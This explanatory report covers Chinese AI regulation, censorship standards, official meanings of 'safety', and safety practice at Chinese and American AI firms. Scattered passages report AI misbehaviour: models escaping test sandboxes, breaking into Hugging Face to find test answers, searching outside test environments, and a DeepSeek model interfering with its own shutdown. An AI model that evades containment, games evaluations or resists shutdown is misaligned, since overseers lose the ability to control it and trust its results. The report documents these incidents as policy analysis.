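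A company that offers its own model files it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, through the regulator's local office. A company that builds an app on another company's filed model registers the app separately at the local level. The app must display the model's name and its filing or registration number. Filing usually takes two to five months, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*. Cui (2025) reports that the regulator had 64 services on file in December 2023. By the end of October 2026 it had 1,245, plus 955 registered apps, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

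A national standard in force since November 2025 sets out what the companies have to test. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation of it, gives these main requirements:

- **Training data.** The company samples each source before and after collecting from it. If more than 5 per cent of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy", the company cannot use the source.
- **Answers.** At least 90 per cent of sampled outputs must be free of 31 listed types of risk.
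- **Refusals.** The model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously try to draw out illegal content. It must answer all others, so a company cannot pass by making its model refuse everything difficult.

The list of risks mixes political concerns with ones that regulators in many countries share. A draft companion standard on training data, also translated by CSET, lists violations of core socialist values first, then discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of other people's rights. In a note on its translation of a 2024 forerunner, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, CSET says that algorithmic bias and leaks of personal data are widely recognised risks, while the guidelines for questions about China's political system and history are specific to the country's censored internet.

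Beijing uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. The Party counts its own hold on power as part of national security, so by its definition a chatbot that undermines that hold is unsafe. The Ministry of State Security warns that AI could threaten the Party's rule by producing persuasive, human-sounding argument on an industrial scale (Cowhig, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, 2026). (The section "What Chinese policy means by AI safety" covers the minister's own article.) Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a think tank linked to the intelligence services, listed "narratives" beside algorithms and data as sources of new risks. Fu wants a national AI network to detect threats in real time.

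Elsewhere, the political rules count as censorship because a true answer can break them. The standard asks companies to make answers conform to "mainstream perception" as well as to scientific knowledge. Some other rules in the standard are ordinary safety measures. For example, companies must check their models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The section "Safety rules and practice at Chinese AI companies" discusses how well such tests catch dangerous abilities.

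CSET's translators doubt that regulators can hold companies to the stricter requirements, because the companies compete fiercely and update their models often. Still, according to Ji, the authorities carried out more than 600 inspections of AI services in the first half of 2026 and took over 30 enforcement actions, which included closing some services.

*The party's AI* (2025), a report by the Australian think tank ASPI, finds that the Chinese Communist Party uses language models to automate censorship and has created market mechanisms that reward private companies for improving the tools.

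### Do police contracts speed up AI?

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether surveillance made China's facial recognition companies more inventive. They combined records of local unrest, police purchases, and the software that Chinese AI firms registered and exported. If it did, surveillance would matter even to people who care only about frontier models.

The economists first found that police bought more facial recognition in the three months after unrest. They then found that when the weather was of a kind that tends to bring people onto the streets, there was less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology. They used the weather because it affects protests but has no obvious connection with a police force's interest in AI. Without the weather data, they could not have told whether facial recognition reduced unrest or police bought it where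 they expected trouble.

The contracts also helped the companies. Two years after its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6 per cent, including some for commercial customers. The firm was also three times as likely to start exporting. Police contracts had a larger effect than contracts with other public bodies in the same areas, and firms without contracts were not harmed.

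*Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) compared police contracts that gave firms access to a lot of surveillance video with contracts that gave them little. Firms with the data-rich contracts later wrote substantially more commercial software, and their access to data is a likely reason.

The results are good evidence that repression helped Chinese facial recognition AI, but they do not carry over easily to frontier models. Beraja, Kao and colleagues counted new products, and acknowledge that most were small inventions that did not shift the technical frontier much. They also inferred a political motive from the timing of purchases, since no contract states one. Police video is ideal for training facial recognition systems. A language model needs text, code and very large numbers of chips, and the 10 million yuan a district might spend on cameras would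 cover almost none of the cost of training one.

Frontier AI research currently seems to benefit the police mainly, rather than the reverse, but police video could become more useful to researchers if general models come to depend on footage of the physical world, as some Chinese researchers expect. Language models have made footage from old cameras searchable, though a shortage of computing power may be holding back more ambitious systems. *China Aims A.I. at Predicting Who Could Pose a Political Risk* (Barnes, 2026) reports that a Chinese company struggled to develop predictive surveillance while American restrictions were in place. The Vanderbilt Institute of National Security's *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (2026) recommends stricter export controls for the same reason, based on leaked files from Geedge Networks, which sells a commercial version of China's internet filter. The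 Decoder reports that Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, has also warned that China could greatly expand AI surveillance by 2028 if it keeps closing the gap in computing power.

### Surveillance and loss of control

Surveillance systems such as facial recognition cameras can ruin lives, but they add little to the risk that people will lose control of a very capable AI, because they don't pursue goals of their own and officials can switch them off. They could, however, make such a loss of control worse. If the police come to rely on one platform that holds profiles of the whole population, any person who takes it over, or any AI system that has escaped its operators' control and does the same, would gain an extraordinary means of coercion.

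The Party's habit of control might also reduce the risk. The Chinese government keeps a register of public AI services and can quickly shut a service down, which gives it powers over developers that many Western regulators lack. But the register covers only services for the public in China. As ChinaTalk points out, it leaves out AI that companies use internally, as well as military and other unpublished research. A laboratory could therefore spend months using a powerful model to build the next one before it had to file anything.

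## What Chinese policy means by AI safety

Chinese officials use the word *anquan* for vetting chatbots, detecting deepfakes and planning for AI that escapes human control. The word covers protection from accidents, from enemies and from threats to Party rule. An official who promises AI *anquan* might mean preventing a model from deceiving its developers, a hacker from shutting down a power station, or a chatbot from mocking the Party.

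### One word, three meanings

Xi Jinping used the word *anquan* (安全) in its broadest sense at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, when he promised to keep AI 安全、可靠、可控, literally "safe, reliable and controllable". The official English version, *Full text* (Xi, 2026), says "safe, secure and controllable". The translators either turned "reliable" into "secure" or used two English words for *anquan* and dropped "reliable". Elsewhere in the speech, they translated *anquan* as just "secure".

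A second phrase, *anquan* risks (安全风险), is hard to translate for the same reason. In March 2026 China's planning ministry promised what aisafetychina translates as an "AI safety risk prevention and control framework". In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for a very similar system, against what Cowhig translates as "AI security risks". The English report in the state newspaper China Daily, *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), refers only to "risks". Someone who read only one of the two translations would imagine a programme for engineers if the word was "safety", or for intelligence officers if it was "security".

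A third phrase is plainly political. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) quotes Chen as writing that AI was "directly threatening our political security, institutional security, and ideological security". *Anquan* here means the survival of one-party rule, and a model is secure if it is politically reliable.

Political conformity and controllability are separate properties. A model could repeat the Party's views faultlessly and still copy itself onto somebody else's servers, or obey its developers in everything and still give an accurate account of the 1989 protests. The harms that Chinese leaders name therefore show whether they fear losing control of AI better than their use of the word "safety" does, though they keep adding to the list. China Policy's *Beijing's national security strategy during the 15th 5-year plan* notes that the Party now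 treats technology, data, food, energy, biology and low-altitude flight as security matters.

### Development and security together

The Party's standing position is that officials must pursue development and *anquan* together. Chen (2026), in *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development*, calls this a major principle of the Party's governance and says the Central Committee made it one of the principles for the 15th Five-Year Plan. In its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), China also asked other governments to give development and security equal weight.

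Recent explanations of the formula still give no rule for a conflict between the two. In his Shanghai speech, Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. Two days later, a commentator for the website of the Party journal *Qiushi* explained in *Let the Fine Steed of AI Run Both Fast and Steadily* (2026) that stability without speed is stagnation and speed without stability is recklessness. This explanation would not help an official decide whether to allow the release of a profitable model that might be dangerous.

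Chen's September article comes closer to setting an order of priority. In Cowhig's translation, innovation is the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement". A baseline is a minimum, so developers may go as fast as they like provided they meet it. Taken literally, this puts security ahead of innovation whenever going faster would breach the minimum. But the minimum can't restrain developers until someone defines it, and Xi named no ability or test result at which they would have to stop.

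Writing for *Qiushi*'s website, Zhong Yan (2026) accepts in *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?* that loss of control is a real risk, but insists that China must never respond by refusing to develop or use AI. Zhong says governance has to speed up instead.

### The official record from 2017 to July 2026

The State Council promised "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI in the 2017 Plan, using the same three Chinese terms that Xi used nine years later. The Council mentioned possible harm to jobs, privacy, ethics and international norms, and asked for a system to supervise and evaluate AI safety.

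In July 2024, the Party's Central Committee called for an oversight system for AI safety as part of a long decision on reform. The decision carried much more authority than a State Council plan, but it gave the subject only one clause. The clause is in the chapter on national security, in a passage on public safety, near food and drug safety, workplace accidents and disaster relief. Its position suggests that the drafters were thinking about accidents as well as enemies.

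On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI. Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) reports that Xi wanted AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction" and wanted the country to rely on its own technology and put applications first. On safety, Xi asked for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies. Governments prepare for floods and epidemics in much the same way.

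The 15th Five-Year Plan repeats this request almost unchanged. According to aisafetychina, the planners call for managing an AI system's risks from development to retirement, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. They also want stronger registration of algorithms, more security assessments, and better laws and ethical guidelines. The previous plan had only a brief reference to safety technology. But the only specific harms in the new plan's safety passages are "data abuse, deepfakes, and privacy breaches", with no mention of loss of control, and the planners gave far more attention to jobs.

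Some people spoke more bluntly around the March 2026 meetings that approved the plan. The industry minister, Li Lecheng, told reporters that AI must "remain under the control of people". Qi Xiangdong, who chairs the cybersecurity company Qi-Anxin, warned that AI with "superhuman" abilities could escape human control. His company sells protection against such threats. Miao Wei, a former industry minister, proposed an AI emergency system that would involve several departments and regular drills.

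In his July 2026 speech, Xi made four proposals for the world, the first on openness and innovation and the second on safety. In the safety proposal, he asked for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response "to ensure that AI is always under human control". China had used almost the same words about human control in the *Global AI Governance Initiative* in 2023, though news reports treated the line as notable. Xi ended the safety proposal by opposing countries that overstretch "the national security concept" in AI, a complaint that Beijing usually directs at American export controls.

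The five-year plan repeats the Politburo session's calls for early warning and emergency response, and articles in *Qiushi* copy them almost word for word. This is good evidence that the leadership wants officials to prepare for AI emergencies, but the wording doesn't specify which emergencies to expect.

### Three versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework

The *AI Safety Governance Framework* lists specific dangers. China's national standards committee for cybersecurity issued the first version in September 2024, under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration of China. A second version followed in September 2025 and a third in September 2026. Each version offers guidance to developers, users and regulators. The Framework itself sets no penalties for companies that ignore it, but regulators can turn its ideas into binding standards and rules.

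| Version | Treatment of loss of control |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | A possible future danger, listed among ethical risks: AI might gather resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from people |
| September 2025 | Preventing loss of control becomes part of a guiding principle, and the drafters mention a threat to humanity's survival and development |
| September 2026 | Special attention to AI agents and robots, whose actions can spread from computer networks into the physical world |

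The larger change came between the first two versions. In 2024 the drafters mentioned a machine takeover near the end of a long list that also covered biased algorithms, leaked data and help with making weapons. A year later they made preventing one a general aim. The entry for 2026 is the least certain because it comes from an overview that ChatGPT wrote for Cowhig's blog.

The new interest in agents also gives "loss of control" (失控) a more ordinary meaning. According to the same overview, the government issued a document on agents in May 2026, warning of "loss of control during operation" and asking for access limits, records of what agents do, and security tests. In this sense, an agent that deletes the wrong files or spends its owner's money is out of control even if the owner can still switch it off. The stronger sense refers to a system that nobody can switch off. Access limits and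 good records would help against both, since a system that escapes human control may begin by exceeding its permissions, but they are much less useful against a model that can hide what it is doing.

China also wants these same agents adopted faster. Premier Li Qiang called for this in his work report to the legislature in March 2026, two months before the document on their risks. The government responded to this conflict by letting agents continue to spread, with conditions attached.

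### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen's article appeared on 13 September 2026 in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine that the Cyberspace Administration manages. Its title, according to Caixin, translates roughly as *Build a Strong Security Barrier for AI and Promote Its Healthy and Orderly Development*. A minister's signed article does not bind other ministries, but Chen presents his proposals as a way to carry out the national security reforms in the 15th Five-Year Plan.

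He begins with rivalry. In Cowhig's translation, AI is now the "main arena of global technological competition" and a new field of strategic rivalry between the major powers. He then sets out Xi's thinking under eight headings, starting with AI's strategic importance and the policy for developing it. Only after that does he turn to the dangers. The financial website JRJ (2026), in *China's State Security Minister*, reproduces his six risks:

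1. **Political security.** More than 500 million people in China use AI products. "Hostile forces" can use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread rumours cheaply and turn people against the system.
2. **Cyberattacks.** Models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber make it faster and cheaper to find software flaws and exploit them, which endangers China's critical infrastructure.
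3. **Spying and leaks.** Foreign intelligence agencies use AI to collect secrets, while careless Chinese users feed sensitive data into foreign products. Open-source agents nicknamed "lobsters", a craze in early 2026, can let outsiders take control of a device.
4. **Technological monopoly.** Countries that lead in AI use export controls, industry standards and closed systems to hold others back.
5. **Social governance.** Opaque algorithms and corrupted data can worsen prejudice, it is hard to assign blame for automated decisions, and the law lags behind.
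6. **War.** AI is moving from a supporting part to a central one on the battlefield. Chen's example is the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

The list does not include AI that escapes human control. The cyberattack risk comes closest, but it concerns people or states using a powerful tool against China. Martin notes that Chen did not claim anyone had used either American model to attack the country.

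His remedies follow from the same view. *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*, a report in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, lists Party leadership, a platform for supervising AI safety, better monitoring of new technology and regular public guidance on risks. Chen also wants more research on AI chips, software and basic theory. That makes sense if the danger is dependence on a hostile country, but it is an odd remedy for AI becoming too capable.

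Foreign commentators mostly read the article as a defence of the regime. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) finds that Chen sees risk mainly in terms of political control, technological independence and foreign threats. Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), a Spanish version of a New York Times report, calls the article the most detailed and highest-level account so far of how Beijing sees AI's security risks. In that report, Kyle Chan of Brookings says officials fear, for example, that a fake video of a Xi announcement could spread fast and cause chaos.

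These descriptions of the article are accurate, but they do not establish what the leadership as a whole believes. Chen runs an intelligence service, so one would expect him to write about spies even if his colleagues were deeply worried about AI escaping human control. Omitting that risk would be more telling in an article by the science minister. The omission still matters somewhat, because Chen's list included biased algorithms and outdated laws, which are hardly the business of a spy agency.

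### *Qiushi* on an intelligence explosion

Two months later, on 16 November, *Qiushi* printed a much starker warning, *How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (Qing Yuan, 2026). The author gives no post or institution, and the name may be a pseudonym, which Party publications often use for articles by their own staff.

In the first part, Qing Yuan explains why AI is hard to govern. Advanced agents show signs of continually improving themselves, so regulators cannot predict their abilities with traditional tests. Harm also crosses borders. Criminals have forged politicians' voices and used AI to attack water and electricity systems in several cities. Military AI leaves less time for decisions, and a mistaken algorithm could turn a small clash into a larger one. In the passage that drew foreign attention, Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show "signs of escaping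 human constraints". During an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival.

In the usual English sense, an intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that speeds up until AI far exceeds human ability. The Chinese term, 智能爆发, is somewhat looser, and jacquesthibs reports that some Chinese readers take it to mean an "intelligence burst". The stronger meaning fits the context better, because a burst of useful new products would not give AI goals of its own or endanger humanity.

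Qing Yuan's proposals are mild compared with the warning. Qing Yuan wants shared tools for finding risks and tracing software flaws, rules that each country can adapt, and "red lines" that nobody may cross, but does not say where those lines should be. Because rival powers distrust each other, Qing Yuan suggests they start with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. These projects might eventually build trust, but an intelligence explosion could happen first. Qing Yuan proposes neither a pause nor a limit on training more powerful models, but condemns "certain countries" for export controls and for forming small clubs that exclude the developing world.

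*Qiushi*'s editors would not print such a claim carelessly, but the article carries less weight than one signed by a leader, and no official has to act on it. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of Carnegie calls the passage the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers, jacquesthibs also notes, may see it as the journal's own view and not a change in policy.

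Writers in the Party's theoretical press disagree about this. In June 2026 *Hongqi Wengao*, a journal from *Qiushi*'s publisher, ran *As AI Grows Stronger, What Do We Need More?* (2026). One contributor, Yang Jianlei, dismissed panic about machines replacing people as a misunderstanding that could lead to strategic mistakes, and argued that AI is a tool without will or consciousness. This argument does not address Qing Yuan's worry, because a system can pursue a harmful goal without being conscious. Zhong Yan made the same point in July, using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a machine that covers the Earth in paperclips because nobody gave it any other aim.

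### Concern, regime protection or diplomacy

There are three common explanations for China's talk of AI safety. One is that its leaders are worried about the technology itself. Concordia AI points out in its publication aisafetychina that five-year plans are economic documents, so the amount of safety material in the latest one is notable. Concordia AI exists to promote AI safety and has a reason to look for encouraging signs, but it also acknowledges that the plan names only a narrow range of risks. The Politburo session is stronger evidence, because Xi was speaking to the country's most powerful officials and had little reason to try to impress them with talk of emergency response if he thought it pointless.

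The second explanation is that "safety" means keeping the Party in power. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* describes control of information as a core design requirement of Chinese AI governance, and the content rules for chatbots support this. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, goes further and argues that the Party treats advanced AI as an instrument of political control, economic dominance and great-power competition. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, contrasts American executives who called for a slowdown in September with China's leaders and technology bosses, who said little about the speed of frontier research. On this account, the Party worries most about losing political control.

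Regime protection explains the chatbot rules and most of Chen's list. It does not explain why standards officials wrote about self-copying AI in 2024, when no Chinese critic of the Party was using it. Protecting the regime is also compatible with worrying about losing control of AI, because a party that wants to control everything has good reason to fear a machine it cannot control.

The third explanation is diplomacy. Xi gave his July speech to foreign guests at the launch of a Chinese-backed international AI organisation based in Shanghai. Qing Yuan's article came out three days before Xi met President Trump. Both texts link the danger of AI to the need for global cooperation, in which China would play a large part, and both criticise countries that restrict access to technology. Warnings about humanity's future make that argument more persuasive. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore,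 sees the opposite message in Chen's article. He told the New York Times, in the report Infobae carries, that Beijing approaches AI safety through "a lens of rivalry" and will never trade political security for an international agreement.

Diplomacy may explain the timing of some statements, but it explains the rest poorly. China's leaders used the April 2025 session and the five-year plan to tell their own officials what to prepare for, and *Qiushi* is published mainly for Party members. The evidence fits a leadership that is sincerely concerned about AI accidents in general, has done by far its most detailed work on political control, and has only begun to let its press discuss human extinction. Its treatment of extinction could change quickly, because every ministry would have to take up Qing Yuan's language if a Central Committee document adopted it.

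### What gave way after Mythos

China's response to Claude Mythos helps show what its policy means by AI safety, because the government had to choose between kinds of *anquan*. Chen treats the system as a sign that hacking is becoming an industrial process in which machines both attack and defend.

Beijing pushed Chinese companies to match Mythos, as Mint reported, and in August Z.AI announced that it had. A government that feared the capability itself could have told companies not to build such systems, or to build them only in a few guarded laboratories. Officials may well have seen no conflict between matching Mythos and safety. If a foreign rival can find security flaws in China's power grid, the quickest defence is a Chinese system that finds them first. Chen lists foreign technological monopoly as a danger in its own right, and by that standard falling behind would be a security failure.

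The choice looks different to someone who worries about loss of control. In July 2026, before Z.AI's announcement, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a hacking test. Zhong Yan recounts that the company had relaxed the models' restrictions to measure their full ability but had forbidden direct internet access. The models found a flaw in the barrier, got online, and broke into the servers of the model-sharing site Hugging Face to look for material about the test. Zhong compared them to a student who leaves the exam room to search the teacher's desk for the answers.

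Zhong blamed the incident on America's market-led approach and its lack of attention to safety. Yet Beijing wanted Chinese developers to acquire the same skill that let OpenAI's models escape, which was finding and exploiting software flaws without help. It put security against foreign attack ahead of caution about the capability. The United States had already made much the same choice, since American companies built these systems first. Beijing could still have required outside tests before a Chinese company trained or used such a model. Whether Chinese developers test for this kind of danger depends on their own practices and on the rules that regulators enforce.

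## Safety rules and practice at Chinese AI companies

Chinese regulators review public chatbots before launch, mostly for forbidden content. They largely leave it to the companies to test for the most serious dangers, such as loss of control or help with biological weapons. How the companies handle those dangers is good evidence of whether safety comes second to capabilities, as long as one judges American companies by the same measures.

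### Which rules bind a developer

Ng, in *AI Policy in China*, sorts Chinese AI policy into layers, from binding regulations down to voluntary standards. The Cyberspace Administration enforces the best-known binding rules, on registration and security assessment (see "Surveillance, policing and control of information"). Samm Sacks of the American think tank New America writes that the main purpose of this review is to check that models follow the censorship rules. Developers also face newer requirements:

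- Since September 2025 companies have had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, with a visible notice and with hidden data in the file.
- The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, covers AI for the first time. It commits the state to supporting AI research and strengthening risk monitoring, but it sets no test that a model must pass.
- A regulation on AI companions took effect on 15 July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration and four other agencies issued it, and it bans virtual partners for minors, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026).
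- Guidelines of May 2026 tell developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. Users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions, as Prothom Alo's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* explains.

Many companies told Sacks in the summer of 2026 that they were worried about complying with the companion rule, and some removed their agents from app stores. This comes close to the strongest kind of evidence against the concern, because a regulator made domestic companies give up business for safety when no foreign rival was involved. But the danger was that chatbots might drive users to self-harm, which is a much smaller harm than a catastrophe.

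According to Sacks, China's highest court ruled in September 2026 that the makers and sellers of AI systems can be liable for injuries and property damage. The threat of lawsuits gives a company a reason to prevent ordinary accidents, but it is a weaker safeguard against a disaster that would cost more than the company could pay.

Developers mainly have guidance on catastrophic risks. The AI Safety Governance Framework describes loss of control but sets no penalties. National standards allow developers to hire outside testers. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), China's counterpart to the British and American testing institutes is a network called CnAISDA, which opened in February 2025. Its founders did not design it to test models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT, a state think tank, runs safety assessments and invites companies to register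 for them. The national standards committee also has a group on AI safety. Its chair, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called in March 2026 for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to AI Safety in China.

The US federal government largely leaves American AI companies to regulate themselves. But California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, and European Union rules also apply to American companies selling there. American developers therefore publish some of their safety documents to meet legal deadlines that their Chinese competitors mostly do not face.

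### What the companies publish

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, promised to set up safety teams, protect data and attack their own models in search of weaknesses. ZDNet Korea's *말로만 끝내지 않는 中…AI 안전 논문 폭증에 연구그룹 '3배' 늘었다* summarises what Concordia AI found when it checked their publications in mid-2025. Nine of 13 leading developers had published technical reports, but only three gave specific results of safety tests. None gave results for chemical and biological weapons or for loss of control.

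DeepSeek released its v3.2 model in December 2025 without mentioning any safety tests in the documentation. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* points out that the company may have run tests without publishing the results. In the same month, Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* reported that researchers at the China Media Project easily got instructions for making weapons and drugs from DeepSeek and Alibaba chatbots, despite the chatbots' political censorship. OpenAI closed the researchers' accounts after a single attempt.

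The Bulgarian news site Actualno reports that the analysis firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety results for about 31 of them (3.6 per cent). The count probably includes many small variants of the same model, which few developers anywhere would test separately, so the low percentage may overstate how much these companies neglect safety testing.

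DeepSeek changed course on 3 December 2026, when it published a 12-page risk policy. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company will assess each new model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It will then compare the model in each area with the best open-weight model and the leading closed ones.

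| Level | Ability in a risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | Standard procedure |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis of "red lines" (unacceptable levels of danger), measures to reduce risk, tests without safety filters, and approval by the company's ethics committee |
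| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | No release unless the analysis documents a safety margin below the red lines and the committee approves |

DeepSeek also promised to keep its safety testers independent of the teams that release models. But it relies on expert judgement and sets no numerical limits, and it has not committed to publishing the full analysis for its most capable models.

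The comparison with other companies' models is the most sensible part of the policy, because a model that is worse at hacking than one already available for download gives attackers little that they don't have. It is also the policy's main weakness. Once any company has released a dangerous open model, DeepSeek can treat every slightly weaker model as L1, so one careless competitor could lower DeepSeek's standards without anyone at DeepSeek deciding to do so.

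There is less information about staff and money. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that Alibaba has safety staff in both its Qwen model team and its security department, and that ByteDance had set up a new safety department by October 2026. Z.AI has promised to spend billions of dollars over the next two years on understanding how AI makes decisions. That would be a very large investment, but the promise doesn't show how much the company has already spent.

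Outsiders might not hear about a serious accident at a Chinese AI laboratory. Colville explains in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. The United States has no general federal requirement for public disclosure either, although OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Z.AI used to publish a list of security flaws found by its GLM-5.3 model, but it has taken the list down and will report future findings through state databases.

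DeepSeek, Z.AI and Xiaomi have all admitted in technical papers that agents looked for answers outside their test environments, with DeepSeek giving the most detail. Colville found no evidence that a Chinese model had broken out of a properly secured environment during its developer's own training or testing, but the companies disclose so little that this is only mildly reassuring.

### How Chinese and American companies compare

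The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, news reports, test results and a survey of the companies. Seven experts then graded the companies from A to F in six areas. The institute averaged the grades into an overall score, with an A worth 4 and a C worth 2.

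| Company | Country | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta | US | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F |
| Z.AI | China | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F |
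| xAI | US | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F |

The three Chinese companies average 0.74 and the five American ones 1.78. Even so, two of the Chinese companies score higher than Elon Musk's xAI, and all three score higher than Mistral, which is based in a region with strict AI laws. Z.AI and Alibaba also do better than Meta and xAI on current harms, which includes performance on standard safety tests. But Z.AI and Alibaba both get an F in risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities. They also get an F in existential safety, as do Meta and xAI. These results are consistent with rules that cover what chatbots tell the public and require little else.

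The Index probably makes Chinese companies look somewhat worse than they are. The experts relied mostly on public information, so a company that tests its models in private gets the same grade as one that does not test. Z.AI was the only Chinese company to return the survey. Some indicators also reward companies for joining European or G7 schemes, or for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence for now, which is a political position as much as a safety practice. The grades also predate DeepSeek's new policy. The institute tried to correct for the bias by briefing the experts on Chinese law, and one of the seven experts, Zeng Yi, runs a safety institute in Beijing.

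The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models approach dangerous limits, and some of the revised promises depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it. The Index's reviewers found that no company had run controlled trials of how much the models they graded help people cause harm, and that almost none had arranged an independent review of its safety tests.

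Concordia AI monitors risk by testing models directly rather than judging companies by their paperwork. Its first report, summarised in *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, covered 15 developers around the world in four areas (cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control). In May 2026 Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold. Concordia tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well as Chinese developers, so these trends do not show that the problem is specific to China.

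### Government tests of Kimi K3

UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking ability in July 2026. On a benchmark about exploiting software flaws, K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. The models also attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven.

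A single success means K3 can sometimes break into a small, poorly defended network by itself if someone gives it a way in. The simulation had no human defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, so a real attack would be harder.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. This finding is not a fair comparison with American companies, because the testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. The public versions keep those safeguards on.

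Prothom Alo reports that K3 also got past the limits of a test environment at the British institute in August. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that K3 did not try to break into other companies' websites. Some OpenAI and Anthropic models had done so. On this evidence, K3 was less capable than the best American models but no easier to contain.

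### Should companies release the weights?

Moonshot released K3's weights anyway. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the Party-run Global Times, presented the release as a sign of national strength. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials did not see an unacceptable risk in the open release of K3 or of earlier models from DeepSeek and Z.AI.

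Open release serves several of Beijing's aims. Free models help AI spread quickly among Chinese companies, and foreign developers come to depend on Chinese technology. Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* gives an estimate that about 70 per cent of the adapted models on Hugging Face are now based on Chinese ones. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* gives examples from both friendly and rival countries: Singapore's flagship model uses Alibaba's Qwen, and a large Japanese model that received government support turned out to use a DeepSeek model.

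There is also a safety case for openness, because defenders can run an open model on their own machines, adapt it and use it on confidential data. When OpenAI's escaped agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company investigated with GLM-5.2 because the more restricted American models had proved less useful. Moonshot similarly argues in The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that openness lets more organisations check their own software, including old systems that nobody else looks at.

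Attackers get the same advantages and can also remove the safeguards. Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to interfere with its own shutdown in 12 per cent of tests with the provider's filters on and 40 per cent with them off. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without those filters. Ding and Anderson report that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

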